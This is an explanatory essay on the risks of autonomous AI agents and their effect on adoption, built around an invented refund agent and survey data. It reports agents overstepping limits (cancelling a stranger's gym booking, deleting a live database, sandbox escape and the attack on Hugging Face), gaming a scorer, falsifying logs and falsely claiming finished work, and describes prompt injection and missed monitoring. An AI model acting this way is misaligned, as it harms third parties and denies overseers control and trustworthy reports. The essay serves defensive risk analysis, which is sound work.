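# Managing the risks of autonomous AI agents, and how those risks affect adoption

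## What an autonomous agent is and why its risks differ

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model, usually a large language model, to pursue a goal over several steps, choosing and carrying out the actions itself. It acts through tools, which are software it can call to read or change something, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system. An agent is more autonomous the more it may decide and do before a person has to approve. Risk management covers everything from choosing which jobs to give agents to stopping one that has gone wrong and repairing the damage.

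In this invented example, a retailer uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent processes 2,000 requests a week, which average $40 and never exceed $500 each. It can read customer email and the order database, issue refunds and send replies.

### The agent's cycle

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", the software that builds the text the model reads, calls the tools and keeps track of progress. For example, a customer might email a retailer to say that a $40 lamp arrived broken. The harness gives the model the retailer's instructions, the email and a list of the available tools. The model plans how to deal with the request and chooses a first action, such as looking up the order. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the text. The model reads the longer text and chooses its next action, and the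 cycle repeats as the agent checks the delivery record, issues the refund and writes back to the customer. The cycle ends when the model judges the job done or the run reaches a limit on time or cost.

During a job, the agent's working memory is mostly that growing text. Many agents also keep notes from one job to the next, so a mistake can affect later jobs. If the refund agent misreads a carrier's web page and records that all of Tuesday's parcels were lost, every later claim about a Tuesday parcel will look justified. Wang and colleagues describe a less obvious version of the problem, in which a summary changes the meaning of a stored item by turning "not checked" into "verified".

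Some agents can also start other agents, called sub-agents, to do part of a job. The refund agent might start one to search the carrier's website and then act on whatever it finds. The retailer would then have a second agent running that it didn't set up and might not know about.

A chatbot that runs on the same model as the agent will make many of the same mistakes, but a person can catch them before they take effect. If a chatbot suggests refunding $400 for a $40 lamp, a clerk reads the suggestion before acting on it and will probably notice the error. The agent sends the $400, emails the customer, and starts the next request. At 2,000 requests a week, it starts a new one about every five minutes, day and night.

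### Who controls which part

The model developer trains the model and can change its behaviour with an update. The agent developer, which may be a different company, writes the harness and standing instructions and connects the tools. The deployer, here the retailer, puts the agent to work and sets its permissions. The cloud platform runs the machines and isolates the agent from everything else on them. One firm can fill several of these roles, but often no firm fills all four. The retailer can cap what the agent pays out, but only the model developer, which has never seen the retailer's refund policy, can retrain the model.

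When a fault occurs where these parties' systems connect, it is easy to blame the wrong party. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of a system in which one agent coordinated several others. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had cut off the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The test set's labellers had blamed another agent for 21 of those 25 failures.

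### Risk and its causes

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and the two need separate attention. If the refund agent pays one request in a hundred twice, the retailer loses 20 × $40, or $800 a week. Another fault might have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in any given week, but cause the agent to pay the $500 maximum on every request until someone notices at the week's end. The retailer would then pay $1 million when it should have paid at most $80,000. Multiplying the excess of $920,000 by its likelihood gives an expected loss of $920 a week, close to that of the double payments. But the retailer can treat the double payments as a running cost, whereas a single week with the other fault might put it out of business.

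In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies, from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They recommend rating an agent's actions by reversibility as well as impact and likelihood. Reversibility is a good addition because a retailer can sometimes recover a refund but can't unsend an email that discloses another customer's address.

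An agent can cause harm because it malfunctions, for example by misreading an order number and refunding the wrong person, or because someone attacks it. The attack most specific to agents is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads. The agent may then follow them as if they came from its user. Without a password, a fraudster could email an address that the retailer's agent reads, ask about a lamp, and add in white text on a white background that a supervisor has approved a $500 refund and the agent should issue it at once. This can work because the model receives the email in the same stream of text as the retailer's real instructions.

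An agent may also pursue its assigned goal by means nobody wanted, which researchers call specification gaming. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they require restarts. Similarly, a refund agent told to keep the number of open complaints low could do so by paying every claim, including false ones.

These causes require different tests. Malfunctions tend to occur at a fairly steady rate when a tester gives the agent ordinary requests. An attacker looks for one message that works and sends it repeatedly, so a low average failure rate is little evidence that the agent is safe from attack. Specification gaming can look like success on the measure the retailer is tracking.

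### Five places to look

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks in another way, mostly by where in the system the weakness lies.

| Category | The weakness | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent holds more access than its job needs. | To save set-up time, the retailer gives the agent an administrator's account in the payment system. Anyone who hijacks the agent can now redirect supplier payments too. |
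| Design and configuration | The people who build or set up the system make insecure choices. | At noon a manager withdraws the agent's right to pay claims on one product line. The payment system checks rights only at the morning restart, so the refunds continue all afternoon. |
| Behaviour | The agent acts in ways nobody expected, or an attacker steers it. | The agent pays false claims because paying closes complaints fastest. |
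| Structure | Links between agents, tools and outside components spread a failure. | A sub-agent cannot open the carrier's website and makes up the answer "parcel lost". The refund agent takes this as fact and pays. |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace a result back to its cause. | A customer receives two refunds. The log shows both payments but not the text the model had read, so the retailer cannot tell whether the model, the harness or its own settings were at fault. |

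The agencies put privilege first, arguing that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. In their scenario, a procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. A criminal compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and so inherits the agent's rights to alter contracts and approve payments. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few rights gets a trusted party with many rights to act for them. The logs look normal because the trusted agent made the payments.

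The categories overlap a good deal. The agencies list prompt injection under behaviour, but the damage it does depends on privilege, and how long it goes on depends on accountability. The agencies illustrate each category with a hypothetical scenario, so the list doesn't show how often each kind of failure occurs. It is more useful for deciding where to inspect than for adding up separate risks.

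### The arithmetic of long tasks

Part of the danger comes from the number of steps an agent takes. If an agent gets each step right 99 times in 100, its chance of getting N steps in a row right is 0.99 to the power N. That chance is about 61% for 50 steps and falls below half at 69.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show how many steps an agent can complete at a given success rate. If p is the reliability per step, an agent can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. A small gain in p therefore allows much longer tasks. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps an agent can complete half the time from 69 to 693. But to finish even 50 steps without error 99% of the time, an agent can make only about one mistake in 5,000 steps.

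A routine refund might take six steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it would complete about 94% of requests without an error. It would make at least one error in about 117 of the 2,000 requests each week.

The calculation assumes that each step has the same probability of success regardless of what happened before, and that the agent never corrects an error, so a single mistake makes the whole task fail. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions and show that the first can be wrong. They gave models a list of words with number values and asked them to add the value of a given word to a running total at each turn, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Almost every model got the first step right nearly every time, but even the best model in that trial got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. The more wrong totals the researchers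 then planted in the record of earlier turns, the worse the models did on later ones. Larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, so in agents that use such models, one error is probably less likely to lead to others, at least on tasks as simple as addition.

Data from real tasks are harder to interpret. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, measured the length of tasks by how long they take a person. Models of that period succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks four to six times shorter than those on which they succeeded half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time explained these data well. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at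 which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. He withdrew the idea in 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another analyst had fitted a more flexible curve.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of this kind cannot establish that an agent's failure rate falls during a long task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 99.9% chance of success at each step, and half are hard, with a 95% chance. The agent would complete 51% of tasks that are 50 steps long. If every task had the same constant failure rate, it would complete 26% at 100 steps (0.51 squared). It actually completes 46%, because nearly all the hard tasks have failed by then and most of the easy ones have not. The failure rate appears to fall even though it is constant within each task. Running the same task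 several times can help distinguish this effect from a real fall in the rate. Zhao did this with data from METR, the research organisation behind the Kwa study. In the older release of the data, the repeated runs were evidence against a constant or falling rate for five leading models. In the newer release, the answer depended on how METR had obtained its human completion times. The result also rests on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. I would not plan a deployment on the assumption that an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it runs.

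An agent's chance of avoiding irreversible failure rises sharply if it can recover from errors. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small model using made-up numbers. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that carries an error has a 5% chance of ending in irreversible failure. If the agent never repairs anything, only about one run in ten avoids that failure for 100 steps. If it has a one-in-four chance per step of clearing an error it carries, about six in ten do, because errors last for less time even though the agent is just as prone to making them.

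Kwa and colleagues found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat the action that had failed. Outside checks can improve results greatly. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a task into the smallest possible steps and corrected errors along the way. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that a model correcting itself without outside feedback does not reliably reason better and can reason worse.

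When agents fail, they have often missed evidence of an error. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that 68 contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 60 of those, no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. An AI model annotated the runs, and the researchers did not check how far human annotators would agree with it. Because the sample included only failures, it cannot show how often agents catch a mistake and go on to succeed. Still, the findings suggest that agents need a reason to look again at what they have already read.

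Errors also become harder for the refund agent to correct once it has paid. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) makes the general point that the options for recovery shrink as a run goes on. Before paying, the refund agent can easily look up the order again and drop a wrong belief. After it has paid, correcting the error means asking a customer for money back. If the payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, the agent may make a second mistake by paying again to fix the problem.

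## How agents have failed in use and in tests

Published accounts of agent failures come mainly from users and AI companies. A user's account often covers a single task and rests on that person's word alone. Companies have detailed records of what their agents did but choose how much to release. In the companies' best-known cases, the agents were being tested on hacking without some of the protections that customers get.

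### Two failures in ordinary use

In April 2026, Andrew Bird, who runs an AI document company in Melbourne, asked an agent to book him into gym classes. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets people direct an agent through WhatsApp. According to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a republished BBC report, the agent first booked classes months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked the agent whether he could move up. It cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list and told him he was now third.

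Bird learned of the cancellation only because the agent told him. He asked the agent to undo it, but it couldn't. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, the other member would have had to rejoin at the back of the queue, and nothing suggests that anyone told them why they had lost their place.

The gym's booking software did not make the ordinary check that the person cancelling a place was the person who held it. It also failed to enforce the limits that members saw on the website. On Bird's side, nothing made the agent ask permission before it changed a stranger's booking. The Australian Signals Directorate responded with a notice, summarised in GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), that advises people to review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other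 users. Following that advice would probably have been enough here, because the agent had treated Bird's question as an order, and he says he never wanted to take anyone's place.

The story rests on Bird's own account. He has deleted the blog post where he first told it and declined a BBC interview. Reports also differ on his place in the queue. IBTimes UK reported that he took first place, but the agent's message, as ABC News quoted it, put him third.

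An earlier case had higher stakes. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted the live database of an application he was building. He had told the agent in plain English to make no further changes, but that instruction was his main protection, because the agent still had the access to delete everything. The agent then wrongly told him he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and promised to separate the databases that agents use for development from the live ones.

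### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious documented case began as ExploitGym, a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. Each agent receives software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. Under the instructions, agents could use only the intended weakness, and any other method would count as a failure.

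Many of the agents got out, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset and later took administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

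*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the exchange on July 17. The other dates below come from OpenAI's account.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal server that supplies software packages. |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the server as a message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission. |
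| July 4–8 | Heavy agent activity knocks the server out. The security team rebuilds it, which wipes the messages. Testing resumes, and agents soon set up a new board and get back onto the internet. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face and widen their access. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly reports an intrusion by an autonomous agent system. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
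| July 19 | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual account activity. |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI traces the intrusion to its own agents, notifies Hugging Face and announces its involvement. |

OpenAI invited outside researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it, rather than to find answers. Within hours of making contact with one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the published description of the test and believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flag.

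OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the break-in did not raise their scores. They attacked another company because they guessed wrongly how OpenAI would grade them, so a person who knew only the goal OpenAI had set would have had little reason to expect the attack.

Broken tasks contributed a good deal to the incident. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be hacked through the intended weakness. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that some took greater risks the longer they worked on a problem.

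Training may have encouraged this. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, to train the model behind most of the attack. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a software package found a way to copy the original instead and received a high score. In a later review, OpenAI found that such elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had reinforced it.

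Several agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the assigned task, then carried on. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. An instruction to stay within the task therefore influenced some agents, but with so many running at once, OpenAI needed nearly all of them to follow it.

### What was switched off, and what failed

For these tests, OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block hacking requests, because it wanted to measure hacking ability. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviews of actions that OpenAI uses in its products. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that running the model with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold.

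OpenAI measured this itself, on its own product, in a single test. If the result is roughly right, the behaviour in July is a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would do the same. The result also suggests that much of the protection comes from outside the model, so a retailer that connects a bare model to its own harness can't assume it will get the same reduction.

OpenAI also did not run automated monitors on these tests, although it already used them to read the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents. It now says that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But the claim is about the system OpenAI had in August, which the company says it had made better at catching this kind of behaviour by using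 hindsight from the investigation. It is less certain that the monitors of early July would have done as well.

An alert would also have needed to reach someone who understood it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. One team had seen the messages and the internet access in late May. When the server failed in July, OpenAI opened a security incident, but the leaders handling it did not know about the message board or see why it mattered that agents were communicating. The security team blocked a known way for agents to gain higher access, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server. The tests then resumed.

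The sandbox is harder to judge. OpenAI had tested it, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. But the design connected every agent to one shared server that could reach the internet, so a flaw in that server was enough to break both kinds of isolation at once.

The outside investigation also had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's response.

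The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The researchers caught several of its errors and expect they missed others. The attacking agents had also falsified parts of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case the researchers found was small and easy to spot.

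### Anthropic's three breaches

The news from OpenAI led Anthropic to search its own records. The company found three incidents, involving six of 141,006 test runs (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Each was taking a "capture the flag" exercise, a hacking test much like ExploitGym, against targets that should have been simulated.

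*Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that a configuration error left the tests connected to the open internet. The models gained access to three real organisations' systems while mistakenly assuming that they were still inside a simulation. The safeguard that failed was an ordinary one, and someone could have caught the fault before the tests began by trying to reach an outside address.

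The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, stopped all its cyber tests that day and identified the three incidents the next day. On July 27 it notified the organisations and Irregular, its partner in the tests. Two of the organisations replied, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

The Anthropic and OpenAI cases need different remedies. Some of OpenAI's agents knew they were attacking a real company outside their task, so a clearer description of the boundary would have done little to stop them. The Anthropic models mistook real systems for simulations. Even a model that faithfully follows a rule against attacking real systems will attack one if it believes the system is simulated. Cutting the network connection works in both cases, if the connection is really cut.

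In a research agenda that more than 100 contributors drew up in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. The cases so far mostly support this. A check on who was cancelling a gym booking, a separate development database and a test of the network connection are all routine measures. OpenAI's case supports the argument only in part, because of the unknown flaws, though monitoring the tests and acting on the warnings in May would have required no new methods. However, a missing check is easier to identify after an accident than before one, and these cases do not show how many other checks the same organisations would have needed.

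### Studies that set out to look

Researchers can avoid some of the problems of case reports by deciding in advance which agents to watch. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined 122 runs from its cyber testing and found 19 unauthorized actions, which occurred in 10 (about 8%) of the runs. With so few runs, this rate is imprecise. Even if the runs were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 4.5% to 14%.

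AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, before its release. The Next Web reported the results in September 2026. In 29.2% of runs, the agent completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people later install. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. AISI simulated the whole environment, so the attacks reached no real system. It tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers turned off.

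The large difference between the models has at least two possible explanations. Astra might attempt such attacks more often than Sol, or it might attempt them about as often and succeed more. A deployer would want to know which, because a more capable model with the same inclinations will still do more damage when it goes wrong. The result also comes from a simulation, and a model that suspects a test may behave better or worse than it would in real work. Bengio and colleagues list models' growing ability to tell when they are being tested among the main problems for safety evaluation.

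*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test that was closer to office work than the hacking tests were. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, a chat service, files, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on a computer. Some researchers behaved like ordinary users and others tried to cause trouble. Across the eleven cases the study reports, agents obeyed people who were not their owners, gave away sensitive information and carried out destructive commands. In several cases, an agent said it had finished a job when the state of the system showed it had not.

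If the retailer's refund agent makes a false report of that kind, telling a customer that it has paid when it hasn't, and the retailer counts finished jobs by reading the agent's messages, the retailer will record the failure as a success. The study shows that such failures can happen without anyone exploiting obscure software flaws. Its eleven cases in two weeks can't be used to estimate how many failures per week anyone else should expect, because the researchers picked the cases to illustrate kinds of failure, and some of the researchers were trying to provoke trouble.

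### Why cases do not give a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of runs in which a failure could have happened. Case reports usually give an incomplete count of failures and no count of runs. For example, the invented refund agent handles 2,000 requests a week, and the retailer might learn of three wrong payments. The known failure rate is 0.15% if those payments came from one week's requests, but about 0.003% if they came from a year's 104,000 requests. The true rate may be much higher in either case, because customers who receive too much money have little reason to complain.

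Anthropic's disclosure is unusual in giving the total number of runs reviewed. Six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, reached a real organisation. But the total includes any runs in which the agent had no route to the internet and so could not have reached one. The rate among runs with an open connection must have been at least as high, and may have been far higher. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, which suggests that failures cluster around particular faulty set-ups. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic looked specifically for signs that models had been able to reach the internet, so the six runs are not a count of everything that went wrong.

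The choice of total matters just as much in OpenAI's case. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, which is at most about 3.5% of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, but 58% of the about 1,200 that used the message board. How likely a single isolated agent is to attack a third party is very different from how likely an agent is to do so once it has met hundreds of others that are already attacking. The 700 cases were also not independent failures, because agents recruited and influenced one another.

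AISI's 8% is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate, but the tests differed, and AISI counted any unsanctioned action while Anthropic counted breaches of real organisations. The gap therefore doesn't show that AISI's agents were 2,000 times more dangerous.

The count of failures is also unreliable because of how incidents come to light. Anthropic looked for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed its breach, and OpenAI traced that breach only after Hugging Face had found an intruder. Otherwise, Anthropic's three incidents might still be unknown, since neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed. The gym case came to light four months later, because Bird had written about it and a journalist followed it up. A company that never searches its records will have no incidents to report, so it may look safer than one that does search.

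Selective reporting can also exaggerate the danger. An agent that books a gym class correctly rarely gets an article, and an attack by 700 agents attracts far more coverage than the thousands of runs in the same experiment that never touched Hugging Face. These biases have opposite effects, and the published cases don't show which is larger.

Wijk and colleagues say they knew a report on OpenAI could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a fuller inquiry would need complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to rerun the models in similar situations. Investigators would also need to search the training data to find out how often similar incidents had occurred before.

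## Whether risk is holding back adoption

Failures like these give companies an obvious reason to hold back, and many people who study AI safety or sell security software say companies are doing so. The Singapore research agenda says concerns about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to the use of agents, but its summary and introduction cite no survey or other evidence for this. It also lists OpenClaw, the program behind the gym booking, among the fastest-growing open-source projects in history.

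The claim can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence:

- Risk stops projects. A company that would otherwise use an agent cancels it, pauses it or never starts.
- Risk confines agents to low-stakes work. Companies use agents but keep them away from jobs where a mistake would be expensive.
- Risk makes developers withhold or delay systems, so customers can't adopt them.

Adoption of agents can grow quickly and still be slower than it would be if agents were safer, so growth alone doesn't show whether risk is holding adoption back.

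### How a rare failure can outweigh the savings

The refund agent shows how risk could lead a sensible company to turn an agent down. All the figures are invented. Suppose the agent saves the retailer $5,500 a week in clerks' time, after running costs. It wrongly pays 40 of its 2,000 weekly requests, at an average of $40 each, which costs $1,600. Each week there is also a 1-in-200 chance of a runaway, in which the agent pays the $500 maximum on every request until someone notices at the end of the week. A runaway would pay out $1,000,000, so its expected cost is $5,000 a week.

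The retailer could instead set the payment system to refuse any refund that takes the day's total above $20,000, and have someone stop the agent on the day it hits the limit.

| Per week | No cap | $20,000 daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| Labour saved | $5,500 | $5,500 |
| Wrong refunds | −$1,600 | −$1,600 |
| Runaway (1-in-200 chance) | −$5,000 | −$100 |
| Expected result | −$1,100 | +$3,800 |

Refunds come to about $11,400 on an ordinary day, so the cap would rarely delay a genuine claim. A runaway would reach it after 40 payments, in less than three and a half hours. Even if nobody noticed and the agent hit the cap on all seven days, the retailer would lose $140,000 instead of $1,000,000, and the expected weekly gain would still be $3,200. Having a clerk approve every refund would also prevent a runaway, but it would use up much of the labour saving.

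The retailer has no good way of knowing that the weekly chance of a runaway is 1 in 200. At that rate, it would have a 77% chance of getting through its first year without one, so it would learn little from a clean year. Without the cap, the agent makes money only if the weekly chance is below about 1 in 256. At 1 in 1,000, for example, it would gain $2,900 a week. With the cap, the agent stays profitable until the weekly chance reaches almost one in five, so the retailer can go ahead without knowing the chance precisely.

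The calculation counts the whole $1,000,000 as lost, although the retailer might have owed up to $80,000 of it anyway. Subtracting the full $80,000 would cut the uncapped loss from $1,100 to $700. The calculation also assumes that clerks would have made none of the 40 wrong refunds, and that the retailer cares only about the average result, although a single runaway might bankrupt it. It leaves out the cost of customer data leaks, which a spending cap does not prevent.

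With these numbers, a cheap control turns an agent the retailer should reject into one it should use. This example makes the claim about risk plausible, but it can't show how many real companies are in the same position.

### Projects that companies delay or stop

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) gives some of the most direct support for the idea that risk stops projects. McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. Nearly two-thirds of respondents cited security and risk concerns as a barrier to fully scaling agents, far more than cited regulatory uncertainty or technical limitations. McKinsey calls this "the top barrier", which appears to mean that more respondents cited it than any other barrier, not that two-thirds ranked it first.

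The respondents all worked on AI governance, risk management or AI investment decisions. People whose job is to find risks will probably mention them more often than managers who want to use agents. The question was also about full scaling, so a company with agents in five departments could give risk as its reason for not having them in ten.

Apono, which sells software for controlling access to sensitive systems, surveyed 250 senior cybersecurity professionals in December 2025, according to *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out* (Mitchell, 2026). 24x7 reports that 98% said security and data concerns had slowed deployments, added review steps or reduced the scope of projects. This figure combines three very different outcomes, so a company that added one form to its approval process counts the same as one that halved its plans. It would be surprising if many companies had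 experienced none of the three.

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an analyst firm, asked about these outcomes separately in a survey of 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that only 2.5%, or five organisations, had paused deployment over risk or governance concerns. Another 46% were already scaling agents across several departments, and 31% were moving prototypes into production. Yet 67.8% said that a security or governance review had directly delayed or stopped a deployment. These answers are consistent if reviews often hold up a particular agent but rarely lead a company to give up on agents.

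EMA also found that companies had paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned 30% of their agent pilots. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* gives 31%. Mascellino (2026) reports in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* that security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of the stalled pilots. Security was therefore a major factor in stalling about 15% of all pilots (30% × 48.5%), though some of these would have stalled anyway for other reasons.

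EMA's figures are an imperfect test of the claim for two reasons. EMA surveyed only organisations that were deploying or evaluating agents, which excluded companies that had ruled them out because of risk, so the 2.5% is probably too low for companies in general. EMA also counted every stopped project alike, whether or not stopping it was a mistake. Blocking the uncapped refund agent, for example, would save the retailer an expected $1,100 a week, so slower adoption would be good for the retailer, at least until someone added the cap.

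Large companies are using agents more. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted between May 4 and June 8. At organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% of respondents said they were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. This year's survey had 595 respondents from such organisations, which gives a simple margin of error of about four percentage points on the 40%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the rise. The figure at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

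Scaling in one function can still mean fairly limited use. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 3% in manufacturing. The survey ended a month before the Hugging Face breach, so it can't show whether the breach changed anyone's plans.

The rise from 27% to 40% in a year suggests that risk is not stopping most projects at large companies, though it may be slowing many of them. The flat figure at smaller companies is harder to interpret. They may have fewer security staff to review an agent, but they also have less money to spend and fewer repetitive jobs to hand over.

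### Cost, unclear value and unreliability

Risk is one of several reasons a pilot may stall. In a survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, one in five respondents said operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI, and about one in ten said costs had constrained its use of agents in particular. Only 37% attributed any operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. Tara Balakrishnan, one of the McKinsey team, argues that the limiting factor is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change".

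Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026) identifies money as the main obstacle, reporting that most companies stay in pilot mode because they can't justify wider use beyond narrow efficiency gains. The refund example shows how small the financial margin can be. If running the agent cost an extra $1.90 per request, the $3,800 gain from the capped version would disappear, and adding safeguards would not restore it.

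Poor data can have the same effect. If the retailer's order database often lacks delivery dates, the agent will misjudge claims no matter how well the retailer protects it from attackers. The retailer would need to fix the database before it could tell whether the agent works well.

Unreliability is hard to classify, and much of the disagreement about what is holding back adoption depends on whether it counts as a risk. The Singapore agenda groups reliability with security, and under that grouping the $1,600 of wrong refunds is a risk problem. A finance director might instead see the same refunds as a sign that the agent doesn't save enough money. Risk is very likely among the main obstacles if it includes unreliability. If it means only attacks, unauthorised actions and rare disasters, the evidence is weaker, and cost and unclear value are serious alternative explanations.

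In June 2025, the analyst firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of escalating costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. It is too early to check the forecast, which has more than a year to run. The nearest figure is EMA's 30%, but it covers pilots at organisations with at least 1,000 employees and includes some that companies have only paused. It suggests that Gartner's 40% was not absurd, but it is little help in judging the three causes, since a project can have all three problems at once.

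Adoption can also rise while the cancellation rate is high. A company that tries ten agents, drops four and expands six would add to both figures.

If unmanaged risk were a major obstacle, companies that managed it well should use agents more. There is some sign of this. Tinkoff and colleagues identified 92 respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and described its impact as significant. In most business functions, this group was more than three times as likely as other respondents to be scaling agents. It was also much more likely to be working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions. But its members also spend more on AI and redesign more of their work around it, either of which could explain the difference. Using more agents could also lead companies to do more about risk, because they have more unauthorised actions to prevent.

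### Work that companies keep from agents

Some companies do hold agents back from consequential work. In a survey of 100 cybersecurity leaders reported in Strike48's *Mind the Trust Gap* (May 2026), 84% agreed that agents should handle first-level security tasks, but only 22% were ready to automate. Unintended actions were a top trust concern for 71%. Strike48 sells agents for this kind of work, so it has an interest in presenting trust as the remaining obstacle.

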